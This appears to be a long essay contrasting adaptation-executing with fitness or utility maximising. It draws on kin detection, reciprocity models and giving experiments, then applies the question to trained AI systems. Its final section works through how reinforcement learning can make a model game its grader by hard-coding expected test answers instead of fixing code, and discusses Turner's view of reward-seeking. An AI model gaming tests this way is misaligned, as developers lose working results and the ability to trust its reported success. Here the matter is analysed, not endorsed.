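The rule can therefore be the best one available, and so fit a model of fitness maximisation, even when it leads a warbler to waste a summer feeding a cuckoo. The model describes the rule's average performance across all nests, whereas a bird that maximised its fitness in each nest would stop feeding the cuckoo.

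Some critics think the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness confuses two levels of description. A chess program maximises the value of its position by executing instructions. In the same way, they say, an organism maximises its expected fitness by executing its adaptations, even if its expectations are sometimes wrong, as the program's are.

"Executing" and "maximising" are not opposites. Both describe a chess program, because it compares moves even when its scores are wrong. But nothing known about the feeding rule of a warbler raising a cuckoo chick requires the bird to compare how many descendants it would leave by feeding the chick and by deserting it. Saying that the bird "expects" the cuckoo to carry its genes adds nothing to the description of the cues. Choosing the expectations to fit the behaviour would make the claim that the bird maximises as empty as rewriting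 its utility function after each choice would.

### How people recognise their siblings

People can say who their brothers and sisters are, and these beliefs may guide whom they help. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) looked for evidence of an older mechanism that works from cues.

Lieberman and colleagues reasoned that a mechanism for detecting kin could not learn which local cues indicate kinship, because testing the cues would require already having identified the relatives. Selection must therefore have supplied the cues. For an older child, the best cue would be seeing its own mother care for a newborn. Younger siblings were not yet alive when their mother nursed the older ones, so they would have to rely on how long they lived with the other child while both were under the parents' care. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that the brain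 combines these cues into a "kinship index" for each familiar person, which then influences both willingness to help and aversion to incest.

The research as a whole included more than 600 people. The study of helping had 154 participants aged 16 to 21, 107 of them women, and covered 287 sibling pairs. Participants reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and rated their willingness to donate a kidney to that sibling on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers added the two answers to get an altruism score. They counted the newborn cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same biological mother.

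| | Pairs | Mean altruism score | Correlation between altruism and years of living together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn cue present | 102 | 8.49 | 0.05 |
| Newborn cue absent | 185 | 6.97 | 0.41 |

Participants who had not seen their mother care for their newborn sibling helped that sibling more the longer the two had lived together before the age of 18. Participants who had seen this helped a good deal however long they had lived together. The fitted lines suggest that it took 14 to 18 years of living together to produce the same level of altruism as this cue.

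Lieberman and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the brain uses the stronger cue when it is available and falls back on the weaker one when it isn't. If each cue simply added to the desire to help, extra years together would increase helping whether or not the newborn cue was present. The results for older siblings alone also support their conclusion. Among 128 pairs, the newborn cue still predicted altruism after controlling for years together, with a correlation of 0.22, whereas the correlation for years together fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after controlling for the newborn cue.

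How long participants had lived with a sibling predicted helping and aversion to incest better than their conscious beliefs about whether the sibling was a genetic relative. Participants who had lived with a sibling longer were more altruistic towards them even when they believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, though a person whose aim was to help genetic relatives would have discounted those years.

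The answers about favours and kidneys followed the same pattern, which is hard to explain by siblings who lived together for longer still sharing a home, since that would make favours easier but would not affect the answers about kidneys. Years with a sibling also did not predict generosity to anyone else, as they might if close, stable families produced both long cohabitation and generosity. Moral disapproval of incest between other siblings rose with the years participants had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex, which is hard to attribute to family stability in general.

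The study is correlational, and Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that an unidentified cue, closely correlated with the ones they measured, could explain the results. People may also have reported their favours inaccurately, and their stated willingness to donate a kidney was not put to the test. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in altruism towards siblings, so most of the variation comes from other factors.

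The findings are evidence against the view that people calculate relatedness and help accordingly. But they show little about how people decide what to do once the cues have influenced whom they care about. A woman who grew up with an adopted brother may love him, think hard about what would help him most, and choose the best option she can find. She would then be maximising, in the sense of comparing outcomes, towards a goal she acquired in childhood.

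### Helping a stranger who may come back

People also help strangers they don't expect to meet again, and pay to do so even in anonymous laboratory games. Relatedness can't explain this, and neither can repayment if the two never meet again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues pointed out in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011) that nobody can be certain of never meeting someone again when deciding whether to help them. Two people might meet again as long as both are alive, and our ancestors often would have, because they travelled on foot and lived in small populations.

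A person who treats a single encounter as the start of a relationship wastes one act of help. A person who treats the start of a relationship as a single encounter may lose everything that the relationship would have brought. Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the other person 2. If two people who help in return meet eleven times, each gains 11 × (2 − 1) = 11. Someone who refuses from the beginning gets 2 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. Helping is therefore worth 9 more than refusing if the partner returns, and 1 less if the partner doesn't. If p is the chance of a return, the expected gain from helping is

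9p − 1 × (1 − p) = 10p − 1.

| Chance that the partner returns | Expected gain from helping |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 5% | −0.5 |
| 0% | −1 |

Helping someone is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting them again is above one in ten, so it can be worth helping a person you will probably never see again. This threshold applies if everyone you meet again returns the help. If only half of them do, the chance of meeting them again has to be above one in five.

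Delton and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, some of which met once and others repeatedly. Each agent received a numerical cue that indicated, imperfectly, which kind of pair it was in. It then either played tit-for-tat or refused to cooperate throughout. Each run lasted 10,000 generations of 500 agents, which reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. The researchers varied how common single encounters were, how long relationships lasted, how much helping was worth and how reliable the cues were.

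In the first set of simulations, agents formed the best possible beliefs from their cues, and selection acted on how likely they were to help when they believed an encounter was a one-off. On the usual theory, this probability should be zero. In the second set, agents always refused to help when they believed an encounter was a one-off, and selection acted on how much evidence they needed to believe it. In both sets, agents evolved to help even when they had strong evidence that they would not meet their partner again. Their help remained conditional, since tit-for-tat stops helping a partner that refuses. Unconditional helping could not evolve in such a world, even if every pair met repeatedly.

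Delton and colleagues rightly put "irrational" in quotation marks when they describe this helping, because a person who maximises expected gain would also help. At a 20% chance of a return, helping is worth 1 on average. The agent that refuses first decides which kind of encounter is more likely and then acts as if that were certain, which is a poor way to make decisions and isn't part of expected utility theory. Zimmermann and Efferson make a related criticism. They find that once the model restricts the agents' psychology enough for selection to have a definite result, the behaviour that evolves fits an unbiased rational benchmark perfectly. The model therefore doesn't show that people need a built-in bias to help in single encounters.

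Self-interested calculation and a cue-driven mechanism predict different behaviour only when the helper knows that she won't gain by helping. Suppose a traveller meets a stranger who needs help, and is sure that they will never meet again and that nobody else will hear what she did. If she cares only about her own gain, she should refuse. If her helping depends on a mechanism that responds to a friendly face or a familiar accent, she may help anyway, because the mechanism doesn't take her knowledge into account. But she may also help because she values the stranger's welfare, and so could be maximising a utility function that includes it. Her helping would be evidence against self-interested calculation, but wouldn't by itself show why she helped.

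Such certainty is hard to produce. Delton and colleagues note that even in a laboratory, an experimenter's assurances may be undercut by other signs that the participants belong to the same community. Delton and Krasnow (2014) give the example of meeting a man at an airport. You may never see him again, but you lose far more by being unkind to someone you will meet again than by being kind to someone you won't.

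Zimmermann and Efferson also object that the model's agents are too rigid with new partners. The agents can reciprocate only through tit-for-tat, and they can't change course when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. This matters because the advantage of generosity at a first meeting depends on partners holding a refusal against you. If the partner in the example above forgives a first refusal, someone who refuses once and then helps gains 2 at the first meeting and 1 at each of the other ten, for a total of 12. Helping from the start gains only 11.

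Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in a reply to critics, argue that selection should generally favour generosity wherever cooperation is profitable and one-off encounters are hard to identify. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, argues that their model instead shows the advantage of a psychology that learns local norms. Delton and Krasnow answer that explaining this kind of help requires nothing so complicated. Research summarised in *Super-additive cooperation* raises a problem for both sides. When individuals can choose how much to help, rather than only whether to help, neither repeated meetings nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation alone.

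The argument from the asymmetry between the two mistakes is sound and explains why evolved helpers might err on the side of generosity. But it does not show that human generosity evolved this way, because the result depends on which strategies the modellers allow.

### Flexible behaviour and planning

Many behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction, emphasise how well people and other animals adjust to their circumstances. One of them, Austin Hughes, wrote in 1987 that people can tell "with reasonable certainty" which strategy will maximise their inclusive fitness, and then adopt it. In 1988 Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring raised to maturity.

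There is good evidence that behaviour is flexible and often adaptive. Foragers, for instance, nearly follow the marginal value theorem, which states that an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment. Tooby and Cosmides accept such findings but deny that they show what the animals are doing. A forager needs some way of estimating the average to follow the theorem, and biologists who asked how it does so looked for further mechanisms.

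A fixed rule can also produce flexible behaviour. Certain cleaner fish typically begin life as females and turn into males when they become the largest in their group. An observer comparing groups would see fish adopting whichever sex suited their situation, but every fish has the same adaptation, the rule "become male if you are the largest".

Tooby and Cosmides also warn against judging particular behaviours by people's overall success in reproducing. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, but better food production and medicine could account for nearly all of that growth, even if many of the mechanisms behind helping, fighting and choosing a partner worked badly in their new surroundings.

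Prosperous people in industrial countries, for example, have fewer children than they could afford. Paul Turke and Patricia Draper proposed that women judge their resources partly by how many relatives live close enough to help, which would have been a sensible guide in the past. A wealthy woman who lives far from her family might then feel poorer than she is. Tooby and Cosmides call this idea promising. It also shows how the two approaches can work together, since behavioural ecologists can find behaviour that doesn't match the predicted maximum, and researchers who look for cues can then try to explain the mismatch.

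Tooby and Cosmides go further and claim that present reproductive advantage cannot explain any present behaviour, even in principle. This is correct if explaining a behaviour means naming its cause, since the offspring that an act will produce can't have caused it. But biologists who say that animals behave as if they were maximising fitness may be predicting what animals will do rather than naming a cause. Such predictions should succeed wherever conditions are still much as they were when the behaviour evolved. Tooby and Cosmides accept the idea as a tool for thinking, but object to treating it as a description of how the animal works.

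Planning is a more serious challenge because people imagine what could happen, compare the results and choose, which is maximising in the most literal sense. Turke and the biologist Richard Alexander suggested that this ability makes humans close to general maximisers of inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides agree that the capacity to plan is an evolved adaptation and that it lets people live in places their ancestors never saw. But a planner needs a goal and must be able to recognise when she is getting closer to it. Since she can't observe her fitness, her goals have to be things that correlated with fitness in the past.

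Pursuing such goals can stop raising fitness when the environment changes. People can plan carefully to get saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Tooby and Cosmides think that some modern activities do not raise fitness above the available alternatives, including giving blood, anonymous charitable work and adopting unrelated children. A couple may spend years comparing agencies and saving money to adopt a child, though the adoption will give them no genetic descendants. They calculate at every step, but their aim is the child's welfare and a family of their own.

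An organism can be an adaptation executor and still calculate, because calculation can be one of the adaptations it executes. The term implies only that evolved helpers do not aim at fitness. They may reason a little or a lot in pursuit of their other aims.

### Why selection might install concern for others

If fitness can't serve as a goal, selection has to favour other goals, and the welfare of another individual could be among them. *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, explains how this works in general by comparing natural selection to an employer who must instruct an agent before sending it away. The agent should make its own choices, because it will know things about its circumstances that nobody could have foreseen. If it understood perfectly how its acts affected its number of descendants, it would only need to want descendants.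 Its understanding is imperfect, so it does better if it also wants things, such as food, that tended to lead to descendants in the past.

Suppose that getting up at night for a crying baby raises the child's chance of survival from 80% to 85%. A parent of three who stayed in bed would lose, on average, an extra 0.15 of a child, which is far too little to notice in one lifetime. Over thousands of generations, however, parents who minded about a baby's distress would leave more descendants than those who waited for evidence that getting up helped. Selection has therefore supplied the desire to help, and the parent can use what she knows about this baby and this house to decide how.

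This explains why parents might want their children to be comfortable, but not whether they want it for the children's sake. A parent might help only because crying is unpleasant to hear. In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that selection would probably have favoured real concern because it is more reliable. They compared a hedonistic parent, whose only ultimate desires are to feel pleasure and avoid pain, with a parent who also has an ultimate desire for the child to be safe. On learning that the child is in danger, the hedonist will help only if the news causes distress and the hedonist believes that helping is the way to relieve it. The second parent wants the child to be safe, so the news is enough to prompt help.

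The hedonist's motivation to help can fail at more points. Suppose, for illustration, that parents notice a child's danger 95% of the time, and that noticing it affects the hedonist's own feelings in 95% of those cases. The hedonist then helps about 90% of the time and the altruist 95%. The hedonist may also find an easier way to feel better, such as leaving the room. Sober and Wilson did not claim that parents lack self-interested motives. A parent with both kinds of desire has two reasons to help, and is likely to be more reliable than a parent with only one.

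The argument depends on how the hedonist is built. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that selection could instead have given hedonists an unshakeable belief that helping their children will make them feel better, which might make the longer route just as reliable as the direct one. Sober and Wilson also have to assume that the altruistic desire arose, since selection can only favour variants that exist. Their argument gives us reason to expect psychological altruism in animals that have beliefs and desires, but it can't show that selection took the direct route. It also doesn't apply to warblers if they feed chicks without having any beliefs about the chicks.

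Even parents and siblings with genuine concern for others need cues to determine whom to be concerned about. Someone who grew up with an adopted sister may want her to flourish for her own sake, and would want this just as much after reading that the mechanism behind this concern evolved to pick out genetic relatives. The mechanism is in error by the standard of inclusive fitness, but helping the sister still serves what the person wants.

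## What experiments on human giving show

Experimenters can change how much good a gift does and see whether people respond. They can also change details that don't affect the benefit, such as whether anyone can find out who gave what.

An impartial welfare maximiser should help more where help does more good, whoever receives it. A maximiser in the economists' sense may care about anything, but her choices should not contradict one another when the price of giving changes. People who follow rules triggered by cues may give more when a cue is present, even if the cue carries no information about how much good giving does. These predictions overlap, because someone who follows a rule consistently can also make choices that never contradict one another.

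### Changing the price of generosity

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 students on economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. In one decision, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she kept it and 1 point to the other student if she gave it away. Another decision reversed these values. Each point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight decisions, and a final group of 34 made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid both students the amounts it gave them.

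The table groups the decisions by how much the recipient gained for each point the giver gave up. Its last column is based on the assumption that a dollar does every student the same amount of good.

| Recipient's gain per point given up | Average share of tokens passed | Share an impartial maximiser would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (34 students only) | 9% | None |
| 1/3 | 20% | None |
| 1/2 | 21% | None |
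| 1 | 17–24% | Any |
| 2 | 30–32% | All |
| 3 | 32% | All |
| 4 (34 students only) | 37% | All |

Students gave more when giving did more good, but they responded far less than an impartial maximiser would. When they had 40 tokens, each worth one point if kept and three points to the other person if passed, passing them all would have earned the pair 120 points. On average, students kept 27.2 tokens and passed 12.8, which earned the pair 27.2 + 3 × 12.8 = 65.6 points.

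Andreoni and Miller also tested whether each student's choices could have come from a single utility function. A choice reveals a preference for the chosen division over every other division available to the student. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she keeps it and 1 point to the recipient if she passes it. She passes 36, which leaves her with 12 points and the recipient with 36. When the values are reversed, she passes only 4, which leaves her with 36 points and the recipient with 12. Both times, the division she rejected would have taken only 24 tokens, and she could have used the other 16 to give either person more points. A utility function that values extra points for either person would therefore have to rank each division above the other, which is impossible. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (the GARP in the paper's title) rules out such reversals,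 including those that appear only across a chain of several choices.

Only 18 of the 176 students broke this axiom or one of two related ones, and three did so by a substantial margin. Luck is unlikely to explain why there were so few violations, because of 50,000 simulated students who chose at random, 78% broke the axioms over eight decisions and about 95% did so over eleven.

Most students therefore gave as if they were maximising some utility function, but few maximised everybody's welfare. Forty students (23%) kept every token, and another 25 (14%) made the two payoffs equal every time. Only 11 (6%) gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, as the impartial function s + o requires. The share of impartial givers may be even lower, because six of those 11 kept everything when a token was worth the same to both people, and their choices also fit a partial altruist who gives the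 other person's points a weight between a half and one.

The test can't distinguish a maximiser from someone following a rule. A student who always gave away a fifth of her tokens, without looking at what they were worth, would make consistent choices. They would fit the function s^0.8 × o^0.2, where s is her own payoff and o is the other person's, because that function is highest at that split whatever the tokens are worth.

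The group of 34 also faced fixed divisions, such as 10 tokens for themselves and 130 for the other student, and chose how much each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. Egoists and welfare maximisers should both choose ten cents, because that gives both people the most. Students did so 88% of the time, but eight chose less at least once, mostly when the other student stood to get more than they did. Choosing 6 cents in the example would cut the student's own payment from $1 to $0.60 and the other's from $13 to $7.80. Four of the eight still chose consistently, as someone who dislikes inequality can, but the other four did not.

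Giving also depends on who might find out. When a token was worth the same to both people, students passed 23% on average. Andreoni and Miller mention two "double blind" experiments, in which even the experimenters could not link people to their choices. Average giving in those was 9% and 15%. The recipient gains as much from a dollar whether or not anyone can identify the giver. An economist can account for the difference by adding a concern for appearances to the utility function, but someone with that function is not simply maximising welfare.

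### Enduring pain for relatives

Many earlier studies found that people help close relatives more than distant ones. Most were poor tests of Hamilton's rule, which concerns help that requires sacrifice, because they were correlational or demanded little of the helper. In *Kinship and altruism* (Madsen and colleagues, 2007), participants from two cultures endured physical pain to earn money for relatives of varying closeness. They endured more pain for closer relatives, though not in exact proportion to relatedness. Madsen and colleagues suggest that this may be because cultures view kinship differently or because their measure was not sensitive enough.

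Under Hamilton's rule, someone who maximised her inclusive fitness would carry on until the cost of one more second exceeded the relative's gain from it, multiplied by r. The time she endures need not be exactly proportional to r, because how much longer she would last for a brother than for a half-brother depends on how quickly the pain builds up. If the cost of a further second is proportional to the square of the time already endured, halving r shortens the time by about 29%.

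The results therefore fit, at least roughly, with people giving as if to maximise their inclusive fitness. They count against impartiality, unless the closer relatives needed the money more. But they don't show that anyone estimated relatedness, because people tend to feel closer to their closer relatives, and affection built up from childhood cues could produce the same ranking.

### Generosity or misunderstanding

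Economists also study concern for others with public-goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a common pool. Suppose four players have 40 coins each, and every coin in the pool pays 0.4 of a coin to each player. A contributor loses 0.6 of a coin on each coin she puts in, and the other three gain 1.2 coins between them. An egoist contributes nothing. An impartial maximiser contributes everything, and so does a partial altruist who gives the others' gains more than half the weight she gives her own.

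Real players typically start by contributing around half their money and contribute less in later rounds. One explanation is that many people want to match what others do, so they cut back when they see others contributing little. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West suspected instead that many players misunderstand the game and gradually learn to keep their money.

All 236 participants in their 2013 experiment played a version called the black box, in which they knew only that they could put coins into a virtual box for an uncertain return. They were actually playing an ordinary public-goods game in groups, but because nobody knew this, nobody could be contributing out of generosity. Participants also played one of two versions with the usual explanation of the game.

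Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, report that contributions were much the same in the black box as in the standard game. In both games, contributions started at 40–50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth and last round. People contributed less in a third version, which made it easier to see that contributing was costly to the player and helped others. If players had valued the others' gains, clearer information should have left contributions unchanged or raised them.

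Similar averages can have different causes, as Burton-Chellew and West accept. But concern for others makes it harder to explain how people play games in which contributors get back more than one coin for each coin they put in. Both egoists and altruists should contribute everything in these games, yet many players held back at first and increased their contributions only moderately with experience. A player who minded others gaining more than she did might hold back, but that would not explain the later increase.

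Learning also helps to explain why contributions fall at different speeds in different games. In a large group, a player's earnings depend mostly on what others contribute, so she can't easily tell that contributing loses her money. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) compared 237 published games and found slower declines where this was harder to tell. In their later experiment with computerised partners, people in groups of 12 still contributed about half of their 20 coins after 16 rounds, but only a little over a quarter after 40. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated information about other players' decisions from information about a player's own payoffs. Among 616 participants in Switzerland, the information about payoffs drove the decline.

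Other researchers maintain that people do care about their partners. Camerer (2013) replied in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* that experiments, comparisons between cultures and studies of the brain all support the view that people are "prosocial rather than mistaken". In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that participants could start only after answering every quiz question correctly. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other then misunderstood the game. People contributed more when playing with humans than with computers. They still contributed something when playing with computers, perhaps because they were following social norms even though no partner benefited.

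The two sides then disagreed about what counts as understanding. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74% of participants in the second experiment, even after passing the quiz, had failed a question about whether the contribution that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because each coin contributed loses the player the same amount whatever the others do. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that their training had reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues answered in their *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than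 use it to explain cooperation.

In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo and colleagues (2023) told only some participants which strategies would maximise individual and group income, and found that this had no significant effect on contributions. This suggests that ignorance of the best strategy is not the main reason people contribute, though some participants may not have fully understood what they were told.

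Players contribute more when playing with humans than with computers. This gap is the best evidence in this exchange for concern for others, because someone confused only about the payoffs should treat both alike. But Strømland and colleagues raise the possibility that players wrongly believe they can influence what others contribute in the same round. A player who believes this of people but not of computers might contribute more when playing with people for her own profit. Some of the giving in these games probably reflects concern for others, but average contributions are a poor measure of how much.

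Contributions do not fall everywhere. *Sustained Cooperation in a Public Good Game* (Cartwright and Singh, 2025) found steady and even rising cooperation among 176 people in Guyana, which counts against the idea that players generally learn to keep their money. These experiments do not settle whether people maximise utility in the economists' sense, since a confused player can still choose whatever she expects to turn out best.

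### Does effectiveness matter?

Suppose each coin in the four-player game paid 0.8 to every player instead of 0.4. A contributor would lose only 0.2 per coin, and the others would gain 2.4 in total. A partial altruist would then contribute if her weight on others' gains was above a twelfth, rather than above a half. Everyone with a weight in between should switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

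*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that raising the benefit of contributing did not raise contributions when people played once, either in a simple game or in more complex ones involving two subgroups. Only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out made no difference. But people who misunderstand a game may not realise it, so this doesn't rule out confusion.

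People pay more attention to efficiency when they can compare options. In *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems*, participants with more than one public good to support gave more to the more efficient one. But when a good benefited some people more than others, those who stood to gain least largely ignored efficiency and favoured the good with equal returns.

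Donors to charity seldom see what their money achieves, and neither do the people who admire them for giving. In *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism*, Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020) argue that much giving does little good because social rewards tend to depend on behaviour that others can easily observe, so donors evolved, genetically or culturally, to be insensitive to effectiveness. Their five experiments support two parts of this argument. People were more sensitive to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families, and people who could reward donors did not base the reward on how effective a gift was, or even on how much the donor gave.

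The comparison with families makes it less likely that donors are unable to reason about effectiveness. Someone who compares results when her child is ill can also compare them for strangers. Outside the laboratory, though, she knows far more about her child than about what distant charities achieve, and a donor who doesn't know that some charities achieve more than others can't choose between them on that basis.

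The theory also doesn't require donors to think about their reputation, because past rewards could have shaped people to enjoy giving in itself. In *Psychological barriers to effective altruism*, Jaeger and van Vugt add two other motives, parochialism and conformity, that could direct help away from where it does the most good.

Suppose a $100 gift to one charity prevents one case of an illness, the same gift to another prevents ten, and the donor would receive the same thanks for either. A donor who maximises welfare chooses the second charity. A donor who wants only the thanks has no reason to prefer either, so she may choose the one with the more attractive leaflet. Her indifference counts against the claim that she maximises others' welfare, but she may still be consistently maximising her reputation.

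### Known and unknown victims

To test whether a cue itself matters, experimenters need to change it without changing what people know about the benefit. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, came close to this in a laboratory study where people could compensate others who had lost money. Participants were more willing to compensate losers who had already been determined than losers who were about to be, although they learned nothing about the losers in either case. A field study of giving produced a similar result. An impartial maximiser would not have this preference, because it would care only about the size of the losses and the good that compensation could do.

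Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to correct a related bias by teaching people that donors tend to give more to an identifiable victim than to "statistical" victims, whom donors know only as numbers. People then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for identifiable victims without creating any for statistical ones. A welfare maximiser who discovered this bias in herself would keep her total giving the same or raise it, and move the money to wherever it helped most.

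Recent replications cast doubt on the identified victim effect. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans online. They found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one, according to the entry on *The "identified victim" effect* in FORRT's online atlas of replications. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* reports that Maier and colleagues (2024) also failed to replicate the 2007 work. They estimated that the effect explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval that reached only 0.3%.

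The appeal of a single identified victim is therefore weak evidence that cues drive charity. But the null results do not show that donors weigh benefits, because someone who gives $10 to either a named or an unnamed child may also give $10 to help a thousand children. The replications also did not repeat the 2003 experiment, in which no victim had a name or photograph and the only difference was whether the victims had already been selected.

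Knowing who will benefit can reduce giving. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* (2025) describes a single-round game in Namibian villages. Each player could put up to ten coins into a pool, which the experimenter doubled and shared equally among the group of four. Some players sat with their group, while others knew only that their three partners were among 11 people in their part of the workshop. Players who knew who their partners were gave less. Contributions were confidential in both cases, so reputation is not an obvious explanation. But knowing their partners' identities may have given players relevant information, such as which partners were already well off.

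### People who set out to maximise

Effective altruists deliberately compare ways of helping by their results, as an impartial maximiser would. *Effective altruism and the human mind* asks why so few people think this way, given that the idea can seem obvious. It also notes that most research on the psychology of altruism has studied how much people give, and little has studied how much good their gifts do.

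In *Nature loves a hypocrite*, the philosopher Barry Lam estimates that about 4,000 people give a total of $260 million a year to effective altruist organisations. That averages $65,000 each, so a few very large donors presumably supply much of the money. Lam compares the 4,000 donors with the 200 to 400 people who give a kidney to a stranger each year in the United States.

Egoism does not easily explain why people have surgery to give a kidney to someone they may never meet. But their sacrifice alone is weak evidence that they maximise welfare. A woman who donates because she heard about a patient on the news may never have asked whether the same time and discomfort could help more people in another way. An effective altruist who moves a $100 donation from a charity that helps one person to a charity that helps ten has compared how much good each option does, but switching required no extra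 sacrifice. She may care very much about doing the most good with her $100 and still be unwilling to give $200.

Experimenters could separate these traits by independently varying the number of people helped and the cost to the helper. In a hypothetical test, a participant chooses whether $100 of the experimenter's money will help one stranger or five, then decides how much of her own money to give to help one more. The first choice shows whether she responds to the amount of good, and the second shows how much weight she gives a stranger's welfare compared with her own. A kidney donor might give a lot to help one stranger but care little whether the $100 helps one or five. An effective altruist might care a lot about that difference but give little of her own money. An impartial maximiser would choose to help five, then keep giving until her next dollar would do more good for herself than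 for a stranger.

An experiment on effective altruists would have to use real payments, because they know which answers their movement approves of. Choosing to help five people over one would not distinguish them from most people, since participants in other studies also favoured the more efficient option when they could compare two side by side. A harder test would show each participant only one of the options and ask how much they would give. Someone who habitually compares charities should still ask how many people the money would help.

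## Describing trained AI systems: learned rules or maximised goals

An AI system that does good may be following a rule that usually helps people, or it may be comparing outcomes and picking the one that best serves some goal. Watching it is not enough to tell which, and the same is true of a vervet giving an alarm call or a student giving away tokens. The system's developers chose how to train it but did not write the rule or the goal, so they too have to find out by experiment.

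### How training changes a policy

A large language model first learns to predict text, and many developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person, another model or a program that runs tests scores the attempt. This score is the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that actions that preceded a high reward become more likely in similar situations. In this way the model learns a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions.

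Suppose a model can deal with a faulty program in two ways. It can repair the program, which passes the grader's tests 60% of the time, or it can just write in the answers that the tests expect, which passes 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Let p be the probability that the model writes in the answers. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt raises the log-odds of doing so, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of

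α × p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.6),

where α sets the size of the adjustments. The developer wanted a working program, but the reward depends only on the tests, so the trick becomes more common.

The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in the formula for the spread of altruists. Here it means that training hardly changes how often a model does something it rarely tries. With α at 0.1, a model that starts out writing in the answers 10% of the time reaches 50% after about 440 attempts. A model that starts at 1% needs about 3,600 attempts, and one that starts at zero never learns to do it.

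### Training and natural selection

Natural selection and training both shape a mechanism by a score that comes from outside it, and the mechanism does not have to represent that score. A warbler can feed its chicks well without any idea of fitness, just as an AI system can become good at passing tests without any idea of reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not, and the resulting equations resemble the ones biologists use for competing types in a population. The system improves faster at whichever kind of attempt it makes more often. It can in principle reach perfect performance with either kind, so one could not tell from a perfect score which kind had produced it. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions may be unrealistic.

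The comparison with evolved animals also fails in other ways. Developers choose the reward and can change it if it favours the wrong behaviour, whereas nobody chose fitness as the measure of success for animals. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection then acts on whole organisms. A training algorithm instead calculates which way to adjust each of the model's internal numbers. Developers can also test a system before releasing it and retrain it if it fails. Unlike biologists studying vervets, they can give identical copies of their subject different experiences.

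Learning within a lifetime may be a closer comparison. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric a learning process uses from the target states an agent acts to bring about. People are born with few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. They also keep learning while they act, whereas a system whose training has ended acts only on what it has already learned.

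Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. Unlike them, and unlike infants, a language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a great deal of text, some of it about graders, rewards and AI systems that pursue rewards.

### Turner on reward

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained systems do not, in general, try to get reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not be about reward. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. If the robot pressed the button, that would strengthen its tendency to press it again, and a robot that aims at tidiness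 has reason to avoid that.

Turner disputed the argument that training, because it selects for high reward, must produce systems that aim at reward. He argued that evolution selected for fitness but did not produce people who aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. If a system gets its reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

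The best reply to Turner is that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. A model may occasionally reason about what its grader will check, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores. In the example above, such a model starts at 1% rather than zero. Turner accepted this in 2025 and said he now thought reward-seeking was more likely. He still predicted that ordinary training would not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his view, a model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended way to score well, but it may or may not value the score.

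### Cheating and reward-seeking

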